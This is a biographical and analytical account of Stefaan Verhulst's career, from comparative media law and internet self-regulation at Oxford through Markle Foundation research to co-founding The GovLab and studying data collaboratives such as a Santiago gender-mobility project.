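# Stefaan Verhulst: a career from Oxford media law to The GovLab and data governance

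## Oxford and comparative media law, 1996 to 2002

Stefaan Verhulst (born 1966) is a researcher on media law, technology and data governance. From December 1996 to May 2002 he headed a media law programme at the University of Oxford. He then became chief of research at the Markle Foundation, a private foundation in New York that works on uses of information technology. In 2012 he and Beth Noveck founded The GovLab, a research centre at New York University. He also co-founded The Data Tank, a Brussels organisation launched in March 2023 to promote the reuse of data for the common good. His work shifted from rules for broadcasters and internet companies to rules for sharing data.

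The main source for Verhulst's years before Oxford is a short biography by the Oxford programme, PCMLP. According to the biography, he lectured on communications law and policy in Belgium, and founded and co-directed International Media and info-comms Policy and Law studies (IMPS), a centre at the University of Glasgow's School of Law. He held both posts before moving to Oxford in 1996, but the biography gives no more precise dates. It also lists consulting work for the Council of Europe, the European Commission, UNESCO, the United Nations Development Programme and the American and British aid agencies.

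### The programme at Oxford

The Programme in Comparative Media Law and Policy (PCMLP) is part of the Centre for Socio-Legal Studies in Oxford's law faculty. Comparative media law is the study of how countries regulate broadcasting, the press and the internet, and what they can learn from each other. Monroe Price, a professor at the Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law in New York, set up the programme with Verhulst in 1996, with a grant from the Markle Foundation and the cooperation of Cardozo's Howard M. Squadron Program in Law, Media, and Society.

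PCMLP's own history and the Oxford Faculty of Law both name Price and Verhulst as founders, though some other accounts name Price alone as founding director. Titles varied at the time. A list of experts in the Bertelsmann Foundation's *Self-regulation of Internet Content* (1999), a memorandum to which both men contributed, gives Price as "Founder and Co-director" and Verhulst as "Co-director", while the Oxford biography calls Verhulst "co-founder and Head". The biography also lists him as senior research fellow at the Centre and UNESCO chairholder in communications law and policy for the United Kingdom. Wolfson College appears in the 1999 list only as part of Verhulst's address, which is not enough to establish a college fellowship.

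PCMLP now describes its work as research, training and maintaining a network of scholars, policymakers and practitioners. The books are a better guide to its work under Verhulst. Price and Verhulst edited *Broadcasting Reform in India* (1998). Verhulst wrote *Convergence in European Digital TV Regulation* (1999) with Chris Marsden, and *Regulating the Changing Media* (1999) with David Goldberg and Tony Prosser.

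Comparative studies of media law were in demand after the Cold War. Some countries had to write their first media law, and others had to replace the law of a discredited regime. A third group, many of them post-Soviet, had passed a first round of laws and were finding flaws in them. Drafters often knew little about what neighbouring or Western countries had tried, or how much a borrowed rule would need adjusting.

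### How to compare media laws

Verhulst and Price set out their method in "Comparative Media Law Research and its Impact on Policy", an essay in Price, Verhulst and Morgan's *The Speculative Influence of Academic Research on the Making of Communications Policy* (2008). Verhulst was at Markle by then and Price at the University of Pennsylvania. But the method can fairly be read as a product of Oxford, because most of the essay's examples come from PCMLP's work and the two had already published a chapter on the subject in the India book.

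In the method Verhulst and Price describe, a project's managers first draw up a template that lists and defines the things they want to compare, and every country report must follow it. These items are called "parameters"; one might be the limits on who can own a television station. Verhulst and Price want a theoretical reason for each parameter because, in their experience, the central difficulty of such projects is often theoretical, not technical. A scholar in each country then fills in the template for that country. The essay calls these people "native scholars" and the whole arrangement "federalistic project management". Finally, the managers read the reports side by side, record where countries agree and differ, and chart how the answers change over time. Verhulst and Price borrow the division into three tasks from the communication scholars Jay Blumler, Jack McLeod and Karl Erik Rosengren.

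*Regulating the Changing Media* is an example of both micro- and macro-comparison. Country experts each described how their own nation dealt with data protection, competition, control of content and other problems. This is micro-comparison, in which the expert stays within a single legal system and mostly needs access to the documents. The project's managers then compared the selected jurisdictions, which is macro-comparison and much harder. Verhulst and Price argue that it requires a scholar to master the basics of several legal and social systems and to reason by criteria other than those learned in their own country.

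The choice of countries also affects what a comparison can show. A "vertical" comparison is between places at different levels of economic and technological development, while a "horizontal" one is between places at a similar level that differ in politics, law or the organisation of their media. A European Commission survey of the information society, begun in 1997 and extended in 1999, compared Central and Eastern Europe with the Mediterranean countries vertically, and Tunisia with Morocco more or less horizontally.

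Verhulst and Price see four uses for all this:

- Scholars can study law as a product of history and culture. Ideas of free speech vary widely, and some societies put harmony within the group above the rights of the individual. The essay adds that governments can use such differences to excuse authoritarian rule.
- Companies can learn what risks they run when they invest abroad. Some purists would not count this as comparative law, but it has helped to pay for the field.
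- Legislators can look for a foreign model that somebody has already tested, instead of inventing a system.
- International bodies need comparisons before they can harmonise national rules, as the European Community did for cross-border television in 1989, and again afterwards to check whether states have carried out what they agreed.

The essay gives about as much space to the pitfalls as to the uses. Statutes can be hard to obtain, and they may mislead, since practice can be lenient even where the law is strict. The law also changes so fast that a study captures only one moment, when readers need to see how the law develops. The same rule can have different effects in different places. A limit on foreign ownership matters little in a country with dozens of channels but a great deal in one where competition is just starting. An established operator may also cite a foreign policy selectively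 to argue that a reform at home would work or fail.

Native scholars reduce the risk of reading a foreign system through one's own legal concepts, an old danger in comparative law, but they do not remove it. Whoever writes the template decides which questions every country must answer, and a badly chosen parameter will distort all the reports in the same way. The essay also has less on "impact on policy" than its title suggests. It assumes at the outset, "perhaps too broadly" in its words, that research is useful to policymakers, and it does not trace any of its own comparisons to a change in a law.

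### The Bertelsmann paper on self-regulation

By the late 1990s the internet had become a hard case for media law. It crossed borders and changed faster than broadcasting, and many governments doubted that they could control what appeared on it. In 1998 the Bertelsmann Foundation, a German non-profit started by the media company of the same name, began a project on illegal and harmful online content. It commissioned reports from lead experts at four universities. Price and Verhulst wrote on self-regulation, Jack Balkin and Beth Noveck of Yale on rating and filtering, Herbert Burkert of St. Gallen on complaint hotlines, and Ulrich Sieber of Würzburg on law enforcement. Noveck later co-founded The GovLab. Markle's president, Zoë Baird, belonged to the project's wider network of experts.

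Self-regulation, in ordinary use, means rules that an industry writes and enforces for itself, often with some state backing. In *The Concept of Self-Regulation and the Internet*, Price and Verhulst (2000) decline to settle on one definition and call the term "almost always a misnomer". A pure case would require an industry to make its own rules, judge its own disputes and punish its own offenders without government help, which they think hardly ever happens outside cartels. They also distinguish self-regulation, which mainly changes who makes the rules, from deregulation, which removes rules.

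The "self" in "self-regulation" is also ambiguous. Broadcasters who agree not to show certain programmes before a set hour in the evening restrain themselves, but internet providers who agree to block pornography restrain other people and take over some of a regulator's power. Much of the later argument about online content concerns this second meaning, which the paper clearly recognises.

Instead of a definition, Price and Verhulst offer a classification by the part the state plays:

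| Type | What the state does |
|---|---|
| Mandated | Requires the industry to write and enforce rules within a framework the government has set |
| Sanctioned | Approves rules that the industry has written |
| Coerced | Threatens to legislate unless the industry acts |
| Voluntary | Takes no active part |

Britain's Press Complaints Commission is their example of coercion. The American television ratings made for the V-chip, a device that lets parents block programmes, could fall under any of the first three, depending on how one sees the process.

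The state keeps a large role in this scheme. It remains ultimately responsible for the public interest and continues to prosecute illegal speech. It also has to protect the regulators it relies on, because few providers will remove material in good faith if they can be sued for being wrong. Price and Verhulst point to American copyright law, which already shielded providers who took down material after a complaint, and expect content rules to need something similar. They want public authorities to be able to review what the private bodies do. They also consider the threat of legislation useful, citing J. J. Boddewyn's research on advertising, which found that industries regulate themselves better when government is watching.

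They acknowledge that some firms will ignore a code while others pay for it, and that dominant firms may write rules that keep out newcomers. They also acknowledge that private bodies do not answer to voters, and that private censorship "can be more coercive and sweeping than its public form".

Price and Verhulst examine codes of conduct more closely than any other part of the scheme. A code can commit providers to running a complaints procedure, cooperating with the police and giving parents filtering tools. It may also cover areas that filters handle badly, such as newsgroups and e-mail. But a code states an aspiration and does not show that firms follow it. It may be window-dressing, so it has to be judged by whether anyone can enforce it. Rival codes within one industry confuse users, and a complaint can get lost when material passes between companies under different codes.

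Price and Verhulst adapt four criteria for judging a code from a European Commission working group on data protection: whether members comply, whether users get help with complaints, whether the person who decides the case is independent of the provider and preferably of the industry, and whether there is a proper remedy. The working group held that an order to put things right is a weaker sanction than a penalty, because only a penalty gives firms much reason to behave well in future. Price and Verhulst add that regular outside audits can also be a strong incentive.

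An appendix reprints codes, including one from the French providers' association, whose members said in January 1998 that they could not systematically check their customers' personal pages. They relied on complaints, checks of the most visited pages and software that searched for suspicious words. They admitted that the software worked less well once site owners knew the words.

Price and Verhulst conclude that effective self-regulation is preferable to government acting alone. Their evidence is modest. Most of the European codes they list dated from 1997 or later, and they concede that practice was hard to compare because so much of it went unreported. They base their case on reasoning about incentives and on the record of other industries, especially advertising. The paper is stronger as a taxonomy than as a demonstration that self-regulation would work online.

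### The memorandum and its critics

The foundation presented its own recommendations, the memorandum, at a summit in Munich in September 1999. According to InternetNews' *Bertelsmann Pleads for Self-Regulation Online*, 300 policymakers and industry figures attended. The memorandum was separate from the Price and Verhulst paper. The foundation based it on the four expert reports and the discussions around them, and noted that not every expert agreed with every point. Some sentences from Price and Verhulst's conclusions, chiefly those on codes of conduct and on consulting users, reappear in it almost word for word.

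The most disputed proposal was the Yale team's three-layer filtering system. In the first layer, site owners would describe their pages in a shared vocabulary. In the second, churches, parents' groups and other organisations would write templates that ranked those descriptions by their own values, and parents would install whichever template suited their family. The third layer consisted of lists of individual sites to allow or block, so that a news site, for example, could get through a filter for violence.

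The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington group that campaigns for free expression and privacy online, published a critique in October 1999. *Internet content regulation* (d'Udekem-Gevers and Poullet, 2001) quotes the critique's two main charges: that the foundation was promoting a single, government-backed global rating system, and that it was encouraging providers to agree jointly to controls on legal content.

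On the first charge, CDT argued that many people who publish material parents would want to filter do not want to be filtered and will not label it. A system that depends on labels would therefore create pressure to make labelling compulsory, which would be forced speech. CDT also thought the American market was already producing a range of filters, many of which needed no cooperation from site owners. On the second charge, CDT thought the proposed codes of conduct looked more like joint regulation with the state than self-regulation.

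The Global Internet Liberty Campaign (1999) also warned the summit that rating systems might make government censorship easier. Miller, a contributor to the project, reported on a 2000 conference in Toronto in *Views of the Bertelsmann Foundation's Self-regulation of Internet Content Proposal*. At the conference, Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union said site owners faced being blocked whether or not they labelled their sites. He also mentioned an artists' site with more than 25,000 pages to rate. The memorandum partly answers these concerns by recommending that filters let unrated sites through unless the user chooses otherwise, and that governments not punish anyone for failing to rate. But a default setting cannot resolve CDT's fear about what governments would do later.

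Marie d'Udekem-Gevers and Yves Poullet, of the University of Namur in Belgium, took a position between the two sides. In the second half of their 2002 article, they agreed with CDT that unlabelled sites were an unsolved problem but disagreed that the market was working. One of them had surveyed 44 filtering services in 1998 and early 1999. Of the 22 that used lists of blocked sites, commercial firms had set the criteria for 20, and 18 of those firms were American. A European parent who bought such a filter got an American company's judgement of what was harmful, usually in English and usually with the list kept secret. They thought the foundation's plan was better on this point because an independent non-profit would write the vocabulary and families could choose among templates.

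D'Udekem-Gevers and Poullet objected that owners might rate their own sites subjectively or falsely. They wanted outside raters as well, and legal liability for false labels. They doubted that one vocabulary could be nuanced enough for all of Europe's cultures, and pointed out that the plan did not cover e-mail.

On the charge of joint regulation, they found CDT's reading "not fully accurate", because the memorandum has industry write the codes and the state support and enforce them. Unlike CDT, which was alarmed by cooperation between industry and the state, they openly argued for co-regulation, in which private bodies act first and the state sets the limits. Those limits were a fair procedure before a provider permanently removes anything, respect for privacy, and a right to go to court whatever the private body has decided.

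CDT's first charge applies to Price and Verhulst only in part. They did not design the layered filter, but their conclusions did call for "comprehensive use of rating and filtering technology". The second charge applies more directly, since codes of conduct were their subject. They had already conceded the point by writing that self-regulation is rarely free of the state and that they saw co-regulation as one form of it. Their position is close to that of d'Udekem-Gevers and Poullet, and the disagreement with CDT is over whether state involvement makes private rules more accountable or more dangerous. Price and Verhulst recognise both possibilities but do not show how to tell in advance which one a given scheme will produce.

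The foundation stood by its proposals. On 3 August 2000 its director of media policy, Machill, presented them in *Key Recommendations* (2000) to a United States commission on protecting children online. Verhulst also continued to speak about content regulation. At a Carnegie Endowment (2000) event, Marsden argued that in disputes over the internet the American and European governments had largely become proxies for companies, including Bertelsmann. Verhulst spoke later and used controls on pornography and hate speech as his example. In May 2002 he left PCMLP for the Markle Foundation, whose grant had helped to start the programme.

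## Chief of research at the Markle Foundation

John and Mary R. Markle established the Markle Foundation in 1927, and in its early years it supported academic medicine. According to its *History of Impact and Leadership*, Zoë Baird and the board turned it towards information technology after Baird became president in 1998. Its *Markle Announces 5-Year, $100 Million Initiative Aimed At Using the Internet* (1999) set out four areas of work: public engagement, policy for a networked society, interactive media for children, and health care. The foundation would run many projects itself as well as making grants. It announced several grants that day, including $76,500 for PCMLP, which it had helped to start three years earlier.

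### Internet governance

Verhulst was a scholar in residence at the Markle Foundation in autumn 2000, before he left his Oxford post. The foundation then hired him to lead its expanded Internet Governance Project from 1 June 2001, and announced the appointment on 4 May, according to its *News Release Archive*. The foundation thought that states were increasingly leaving internet policy to new international bodies that had no established way of hearing from the public. These included the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the domain name system, and a Group of Eight task force on digital opportunity.

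Verhulst's best-documented role in this field was as research coordinator of the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, an international team that Markle funded. In October 2000 ICANN let internet users elect five "At-Large" directors to its nineteen-member board in a one-time online vote, then cast doubt on whether the public would keep a place on the board. According to the Markle Foundation's *International Study Calls for Democratic Elections, Public Participation in Internet Domain Names* (2001), the team recommended that any interested internet user be able to join a membership, take a continuing part in policy debates and vote for directors. It also recommended that there be as many of these directors as ICANN's Supporting Organizations chose. Verhulst argued that the three elements together would make ICANN's operations much more legitimate.

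The foundation also paid a polling firm for opinion research on who should make rules for the internet, though no source credits Verhulst with a part in it. *Markle Releases Major Study on Governing the Internet* (2001) reports that Americans wanted bodies other than government to make and enforce most of the rules, by 60% to 37%. But they did not want to rely on industry self-regulation alone, by 58% to 35%, and they wanted government rules to protect people online, by 64% to 32%. The foundation concluded that the public wanted a mixture, which is close to the co-regulation that Price and Verhulst had discussed a year earlier.

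### Dates and duties

Verhulst's move from Oxford to New York was gradual. PCMLP lists him as its head until May 2002, eleven months after his starting date at Markle, and the ICANN team listed him under both institutions. He did not start at Markle as chief of research. The staff list in the Markle Foundation's first national security report, from October 2002, gives him no title. The December 2003 list gives his title as "Chief of Research", which was still in use in March 2009.

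The World Economic Forum's *Stefaan Verhulst* lists 11 years as chief of research before he joined New York University. Eleven years from June 2001 would end in 2012, when The GovLab began, so the figure probably includes his time as project director. The exact dates of his promotion and departure are unclear. Verhulst stayed on as a senior advisor. The Markle Foundation's *Stefaan Verhulst* still gives him that title, and the page dates from 2023 or later because it mentions The Data Tank.

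Eco-Business' biography *Stefaan Verhulst*, the fullest account of the job, says he was responsible for strategic research in all of Markle's priority areas, including health care, national security, information networks in developing countries, global governance and education. Markle's own reports describe his part in only one of these areas after 2001, national security.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Markle Foundation assembled a task force of former officials, technology executives and civil liberties advocates. The task force criticised the Cold War "need to know" rule, which required officials to show that they needed a piece of information before they could see it. The rule assumed that somebody could tell in advance who would need what. In *Creating a Trusted Network for Homeland Security* (2003), the task force proposed a decentralised network linking federal, state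 and local agencies and, in some cases, companies. It wanted the president to issue guidelines for the network after public debate.

The task force later worked out how to control access. The Markle Foundation's *Mobilizing Information to Prevent Terrorism* (2006) proposed an "authorized use" standard to replace rules based on nationality and on where an agency had collected the information. *Nation At Risk* (2009) describes how this would work. An analyst would state a reason, tied to a mission or a threat, for wanting particular data. The system would record the reason and the use so that auditors could compare them. Analysts could find data across the government without a central database holding it all, which the task force considered a greater risk to privacy.

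Verhulst took part in the 2002 working group on analytic methods, according to its chair's *Report of the Working Group on Analytic Methods*. In 2003 the task force's chairs thanked him and two others for research assistance. In 2006 they thanked him for "extensive research and drafting assistance", and he was one of four reporters for a working group on government programs. This was a substantial supporting role, though the reports do not show which ideas, if any, came from him. He was working on the conditions for sharing data between institutions well before The GovLab.

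The Eco-Business biography also claims that many Markle reports became legislation or executive orders. This has some support in national security. The task force's chairs wrote in 2006 that the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 had adopted the main features of their network. They acknowledged that official inquiries had made similar proposals, and that systematic sharing was still "more of an aspiration than a reality". Three years later, the task force still complained that agencies clung to old habits.

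Health care was Markle's other large programme of the decade. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Boosting Electronic Health Records* reports that the foundation provided $2 million in 2002 to launch Connecting for Health, a collaboration on exchanging electronic medical records. More than 100 public and private participants joined, and in 2006 the collaboration issued a framework for exchanging records privately and securely. None of these accounts names Verhulst.

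### The 2007 study for Ofcom

While at Markle, Verhulst was also a senior research fellow at the Center for Media and Communications Studies at Central European University in Budapest and the Center for Global Communication Studies at the University of Pennsylvania. Trusted Insight's *Stefaan G. Verhulst* lists both fellowships alongside the Markle post. At each centre, he carried out a project with Monroe Price that continued their Oxford work.

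The Budapest centre was affiliated with a study that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, commissioned on self-regulation and co-regulation abroad. Michael Latzer in Vienna coordinated it, and Price, Florian Saurwein and Verhulst were the principal researchers. *Comparative Analysis of International Co- and Self-Regulation in Communications Markets* (Latzer, Price and colleagues, 2007) compared four systems for rating films or television programmes and four codes of conduct for internet providers to see whether a scheme's design and surroundings could explain how well it worked.

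They first had to define "worked". Compliance seemed too narrow, so they used four criteria, the "4A concept":

- Awareness is whether the public, industry and policymakers know and understand the scheme.
- Adoption is whether firms take it up and accept its authority.
- Attitude is whether people trust it and think it legitimate.
- Action is what happens in practice, including compliance, complaints and penalties.

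They concentrated on awareness and attitude for ratings, and on adoption and action for internet codes. A rating is of little use to parents who do not understand or believe it.

| Scheme | What Latzer and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Film and television ratings, Netherlands (NICAM) | Widely known, adopted and respected |
| Content ratings, Malaysia (CMCF) | Support from industry and government, but apparently little public awareness |
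| Film ratings, United States (MPAA/CARA) | Well known and useful to parents; criticism of secrecy in how raters decide |
| Television ratings, United States (TV Parental Guidelines) | Inconsistent, sometimes wrong and poorly understood; awareness apparently falling |
| Internet code, Ireland (ISPAI) | Good support from industry and government |
| Internet code, Canada (CAIP) | The first of its kind and a model abroad, but fading enthusiasm at home |
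| Internet code, Hong Kong (HKISPA) | Favourable early reviews, but hardly any recent information |
| Internet code, New Zealand (InternetNZ) | Repeated failure to get providers to adopt a code |

To explain such differences, the team listed eight features that an organisation can change, such as its budget, its penalties and the role it gives outsiders, and nine conditions that it mostly cannot change. Some of these conditions affect whether firms will regulate themselves at all. Firms are more willing to do so when the government could easily legislate or when their business depends on their reputation. Other conditions affect whether the public should rely on self-regulation. The case for it weakens as the potential damage from a failure grows, or as the industry's interests diverge from the public's.

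Ratings show how the checklist works. A strict rating shrinks the audience, so producers have a reason to rate their own work too leniently, and some firms will benefit from a trusted system without following it. That rules out pure self-regulation. But having the state rate everything would be expensive and raise fears of censorship, while a single wrong rating does little harm. Latzer and colleagues therefore favoured industry ratings with some public oversight.

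They then tested six assumptions, three for each type of scheme. The results for ratings partly supported the idea that funding information campaigns raises public awareness. Schemes that gave outsiders real power over decisions generally did better than those that industry members dominated. Government involvement made policymakers more aware of a scheme, but the Malaysian case, where state involvement was the most extensive of the four, suggests that it does not raise public awareness.

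The findings on internet codes were less clear. Latzer and colleagues expected fierce competition to discourage providers from accepting extra rules, and the evidence partly supported this. New Zealand was an exception because its providers had not adopted a code even though market conditions there were comparatively good for self-regulation. Adoption tended to be higher where the national association belonged to a recognised international one. They cited Ireland as an example of strong penalties encouraging compliance.

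The Dutch system, which operates within a legal framework, was often cited as best practice, but the study does not conclude that co-regulation is always better. The team thought periodic review could also improve a self-regulatory scheme that already worked.

Time was short, so the team did mostly desk research, used interviews to check and add details, and relied on existing assessments to judge performance. It also chose some schemes because they were already known in the literature as successes or failures. Malaysia and Canada began on the list of successes and came out with mixed results, so the team did more than repeat reputations. But four schemes per group are too few to separate the effect of penalties, for example, from that of national culture or a scheme's age. Latzer and colleagues called their analysis a first attempt and named several factors they had left out.

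This had clearly better evidence than Price and Verhulst's 2000 paper. Unlike that paper, it also gave regulators a way to think about a scheme before setting it up. But the checklist's designers warned against applying it mechanically, and it doesn't weight its items, so two regulators could fill it in identically and still disagree about what to do.

### Does research influence policy?

The Ofcom study was commissioned research. In 2008 Price and Verhulst turned to the broader question of whether academic work affects communications policy. With Libby Morgan, they compiled eleven essays at the Pennsylvania centre for a Social Science Research Council workshop in February, hoping the collection might lead to a book. It includes an essay by Price and Verhulst on comparative method.

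In the introduction, Price and colleagues list assumptions that people commonly make about research and policy: that good policy draws on relevant findings, that policymakers want research or can be made to want it, and that academics can be disinterested. Another is that the supply of research does not match the demand. One suggested reason is that researchers fail to communicate in time or to a wide enough audience. Another is that policymakers lack the knowledge or capacity to use what they get. A third is a set of mismatches between the two groups:

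| Mismatch | Academic research | Policymaking |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Tenure and peer review | Political viability |
| Timetables | Journal deadlines | Immediately |
| Formats | Lengthy | Succinct |
| Agenda | Old challenges and technologies | New ones |
| Standards of quality | Neutral | Political |

They add a sixth, "information about demand and supply", without explaining it. Presumably each side knows too little about what the other needs or can offer.

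Price and Verhulst present the table as part of an idealised picture that the essays should "deepen and challenge", rather than as a diagnosis. They offer no evidence for it in the introduction and do not rank the mismatches, although the remedies would differ. Shorter papers might solve a problem of format, but they would not help a minister who finds the conclusion politically impossible. Price and Verhulst also ask whether academic research differs from what consultants supply. Their Ofcom study shows how blurred that line can be, because it met a regulator's timetable but had somewhat weaker evidence as a result.

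In the collection's first essay, Peng Hwa Ang describes serving on an international working group on internet governance. Ang found diplomats more willing to listen than expected, perhaps because the subject was new and governments lacked expertise, but the diplomats took over the final wording.

Ang had also designed a model of self-regulation in which respected outsiders, such as retired judges, would hear final appeals. An international body dismissed the model as "gold-plating", but a consumer association in Singapore adopted it and used the final committee only a few times in several years. Ang tells the story to warn academics against holding out for an ideal arrangement. The list of mismatches does not include this problem.

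Ang gives another example of how hard influence is to trace. At a discussion attended by a senior civil servant, Ang complained that Singapore was the only one of ten countries in a media law project to require copyright clearance for its statutes. The government dropped the requirement soon afterwards, but Ang could not be sure the remark had made any difference.

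## Co-founding The GovLab with Beth Noveck

Verhulst and Beth Noveck were both experts on the 1999 Bertelsmann project, he on self-regulation and she on filtering. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *Beth Simone Noveck*, she later joined the Obama administration as a deputy chief technology officer. There she ran a programme to make government more open and helped design data.gov, the federal site for public data. In 2012 she and Verhulst founded the Governance Lab (The GovLab) at New York University (NYU).

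The GovLab (2013) made its case by pointing to the age of political institutions. Representative democracy was designed in the eighteenth century and gives most people little to do between elections. Bureaucracy dates from the nineteenth century and relies on its own professionals, even though outsiders can now easily work together at a distance. The lab wanted institutions to find people with useful knowledge of a problem, with or without formal credentials, and ask them specific questions. It built on Peer to Patent, an earlier network through which volunteer scientists and technologists sent information to US patent examiners.

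The lab's favourite illustration was PulsePoint, an app then running in 350 American communities. Emergency services use it to alert registered people who know CPR when someone nearby has a cardiac arrest. The GovLab imagined a city similarly calling on residents who understood finance or schools. The comparison has limits, because everyone agrees on what to do about a cardiac arrest, while few policy questions have such an agreed answer. The lab recognised a related danger, that targeted participation could turn into technocracy, and listed it among its unanswered questions.

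### Action research

The GovLab describes its method as action research, in which researchers run a project with the people who have the problem and study what happens. The lab's *Learning by Doing* (2013) takes the idea from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who wrote that "research that produces nothing but books will not suffice". The lab looked for projects with several partner institutions that were willing to change and to share what they learned. Each project had to include research on what worked, using methods such as randomised controlled trials, and to produce results that others could use.

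The first projects all concerned expertise:

- At NYU, where 55,000 people worked, studied or lived, the lab asked whether people were more likely to take part if it matched them to questions they knew something about.
- With ICANN, whose elections Verhulst had studied for the Markle Foundation, it asked whether search tools could find technical experts anywhere in the world.
- With cities it had yet to choose, it planned to test whether a simple form asking people what they knew would make them more likely to participate.

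The ICANN project shows a difficulty with the method. Noveck chaired the ICANN panel that The GovLab was to advise. The lab would also design platforms for bringing in outside experts and write the protocols for studying whether those platforms worked. Working this closely with an institution lets researchers see decisions as people make them, but it also means that they evaluate their own designs. A randomised trial only partly solves this problem, since the same people still choose what counts as success.

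In an essay for The GovLab, Verhulst argued that action research often falls short of its potential because it is still tied to older methodologies, and he tried to update both its theory and practice.

### Money and the division of work

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation was the main funder on record. MacArthur Foundation's *New York University* and MacArthur Foundation's *New York University, Tandon School of Engineering* list three relevant grants, which add up to $8.8 million:

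| Year | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $800,000 | 1 year | Plan a possible research network on technology and democratic institutions |
| 2013 | $5,000,000 | 4 years 8 months | Run the Research Network on Opening Governance |
| 2016 | $3,000,000 | 2 years 9 months | Continue the network's research and spread its findings |

The entry for the first grant does not name The GovLab, but the grant's purpose matches the network the lab later ran. The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation paid for the GovLab Academy, a free online training site that opened in October 2013. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, also gave money. The lab began at NYU's Wagner school of public service and had moved to the Tandon School of Engineering by 2016.

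Noveck was director and Verhulst was chief research and development officer. *Team*, from Data Collaboratives, a GovLab project that Verhulst leads, describes his job as building a research foundation for using science and technology to change how governments work. As at Oxford, the titles were not consistent. The GovLab's announcement of its academy (2013) calls Noveck "Founder and Director" and does not mention Verhulst, while NYU Tandon (2018) calls him "co-founder and chief research officer".

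Noveck wrote mostly about bringing the public's expertise into government, while Verhulst increasingly worked on data. An older version of The GovLab's *Team* page also lists him as director of its data program. But they also wrote together, on innovation in government in 2016 and on data analysis in Britain's National Health Service in 2017.

### The MacArthur network

The lab announced the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Opening Governance on 4 March 2014. The GovLab's *New Research Network to Study and Design Innovative Ways of Solving Public Problems* (2014) describes the $5 million as a three-year grant, but MacArthur's record lists a longer term. Noveck chaired the network, Verhulst was its chief of research and Andrew Young coordinated it. The twelve experts included Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician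 Cosma Shalizi and Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center. Google.org's gift was for building technology platforms and running experiments with governments and charities.

Young and Verhulst (2016), in *Studying Data-Driven and Collaborative Innovation in Governance*, set out the two hypotheses that the network wanted to test. The first is that institutions make more effective and legitimate decisions when they open themselves to diverse participation and coordinate better with others. The second is that institutions become more effective and legitimate when they use data in their decisions, and create new public value when they release data to the public.

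These are hard to test as they stand. A consultation can increase legitimacy but reduce effectiveness, for instance when people trust it but it produces a worse decision or delays a good one. Anyone claiming that a data release created "public value" also needs a way to measure that value.

In Governing's *Measuring the Impact of Public Innovation in the Wild*, Noveck described a planned experiment at the US Food and Drug Administration, which needed experts from inside and outside the agency to review thousands of medical devices a year. From 2015 the agency would use a searchable network of expertise, and members of the MacArthur network would test over six months whether this improved the reviews. Young and Verhulst do not mention the experiment in their account of early 2016, but they describe only a selection of the network's work, so the experiment may still have gone ahead.

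They do list a great deal else:

- Members published three books in 2015, including Noveck's *Smart Citizens, Smarter State*.
- The network and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, produced 19 case studies on the effects of open data.
- Pew surveyed American adults about open government data.
- The network launched Network of Innovators, a platform on which civil servants could find colleagues with a particular skill.
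- It trained officials in Quito to prepare for an eruption of the volcano Cotopaxi.

Young and Verhulst also write that the network's partnerships in Arizona "led to the passage" of a $31.5 billion transportation plan for Phoenix in August 2015, but they give no evidence for this. The partnerships were about urban planning and reducing illness from extreme heat, and a plan of that size has many causes. The claim is much bolder than anything in the 2008 collection that Verhulst co-edited, where Peng Hwa Ang was unsure whether he had changed even a copyright rule.

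The 2016 account describes activities but reports no result for either hypothesis. Case studies can show how open data helped in a particular place, but measuring how much difference openness made requires a comparison with similar places that kept their data closed. The MacArthur Foundation made its final award in 2016, and its *Research Network on Opening Governance* dates the foundation's support from 2014 to 2018.

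### How a data collaborative works

The network's second hypothesis was about data held by governments. Companies also hold a lot of data that would be useful to governments, and in March 2015 the network ran a workshop with the White House science office and two federal agencies on "data collaboratives", arrangements in which organisations from different sectors share data for a public purpose. Data collaboratives became one of Verhulst's main subjects.

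The Santiago project, which Verhulst led according to NYU Tandon's *How do women move around cities?*, shows the steps:

1. **A company holds data that it collected for its own reasons.** The phone company Telefónica had call detail records, which log each call and the tower that carried it.
2. **Somebody else has a question.** City planners knew little about how women's journeys differed from men's. The GovLab, UNICEF, the Universidad del Desarrollo in Santiago and the ISI Foundation in Turin wanted to find out. The project was one of ten to win funding from a challenge run by Data2X, an initiative on gender data.
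3. **The partners agree on access.** A company can hand over a copy of its data or let researchers analyse it on the company's own systems. Telefónica did the second. One of the researchers, Leo Ferres, worked both for the university and for Telefónica's research centre.
4. **Somebody with authority acts on the answer.** In Santiago this meant transport officials and urban planners.

The original plan also included satellite images from DigitalGlobe. The published study instead combined the phone records with the census, public transport data and online maps.

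### Women's and men's movements in Santiago

*Gender gaps in urban mobility* (Gauvin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2020) reported the results, with Verhulst as sixth of eight authors. The team started with about 2.15 billion calls from May to July 2016. They kept phone numbers that averaged at least one call a day, had an identifiable home area and appeared in more than two places, and dropped customers with several lines. This left 418,624 people, 51% of them women. The team divided the city into 726 cells of about one square kilometre and counted a call from a cell as a visit to it.

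Over the three months, men visited an average of 37.05 cells and women 28.48. The difference was proportionally larger for the places where people spent most of their time. Men made 80% of their calls from an average of 6.92 cells, and women from 4.79. Women's typical radius of movement was also 1.09 km shorter.

The team then measured how evenly people spread their calls, using Shannon entropy:

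S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a person's calls that came from cell i. Someone who divides their calls equally between two cells scores 0.69, while someone who makes 90% of them from one cell and 10% from the other scores 0.33. Men scored 0.26 higher than women on average, about the increase that would come from dividing calls equally among 30% more cells.

The women in the sample made fewer calls than the men, 4.73 a day against 5.21, which could have made them look less mobile, because a person who calls less will appear in fewer places even if they travel just as much. Gauvin and colleagues tested this by looking only at people who made at least three calls a day, and the gap in main locations grew from 2.13 to 2.73. Men's entropy was also still higher after the team deleted up to half of the men's calls. Calling habits therefore do not explain the result, although the team had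 no data on age and could not rule out its influence.

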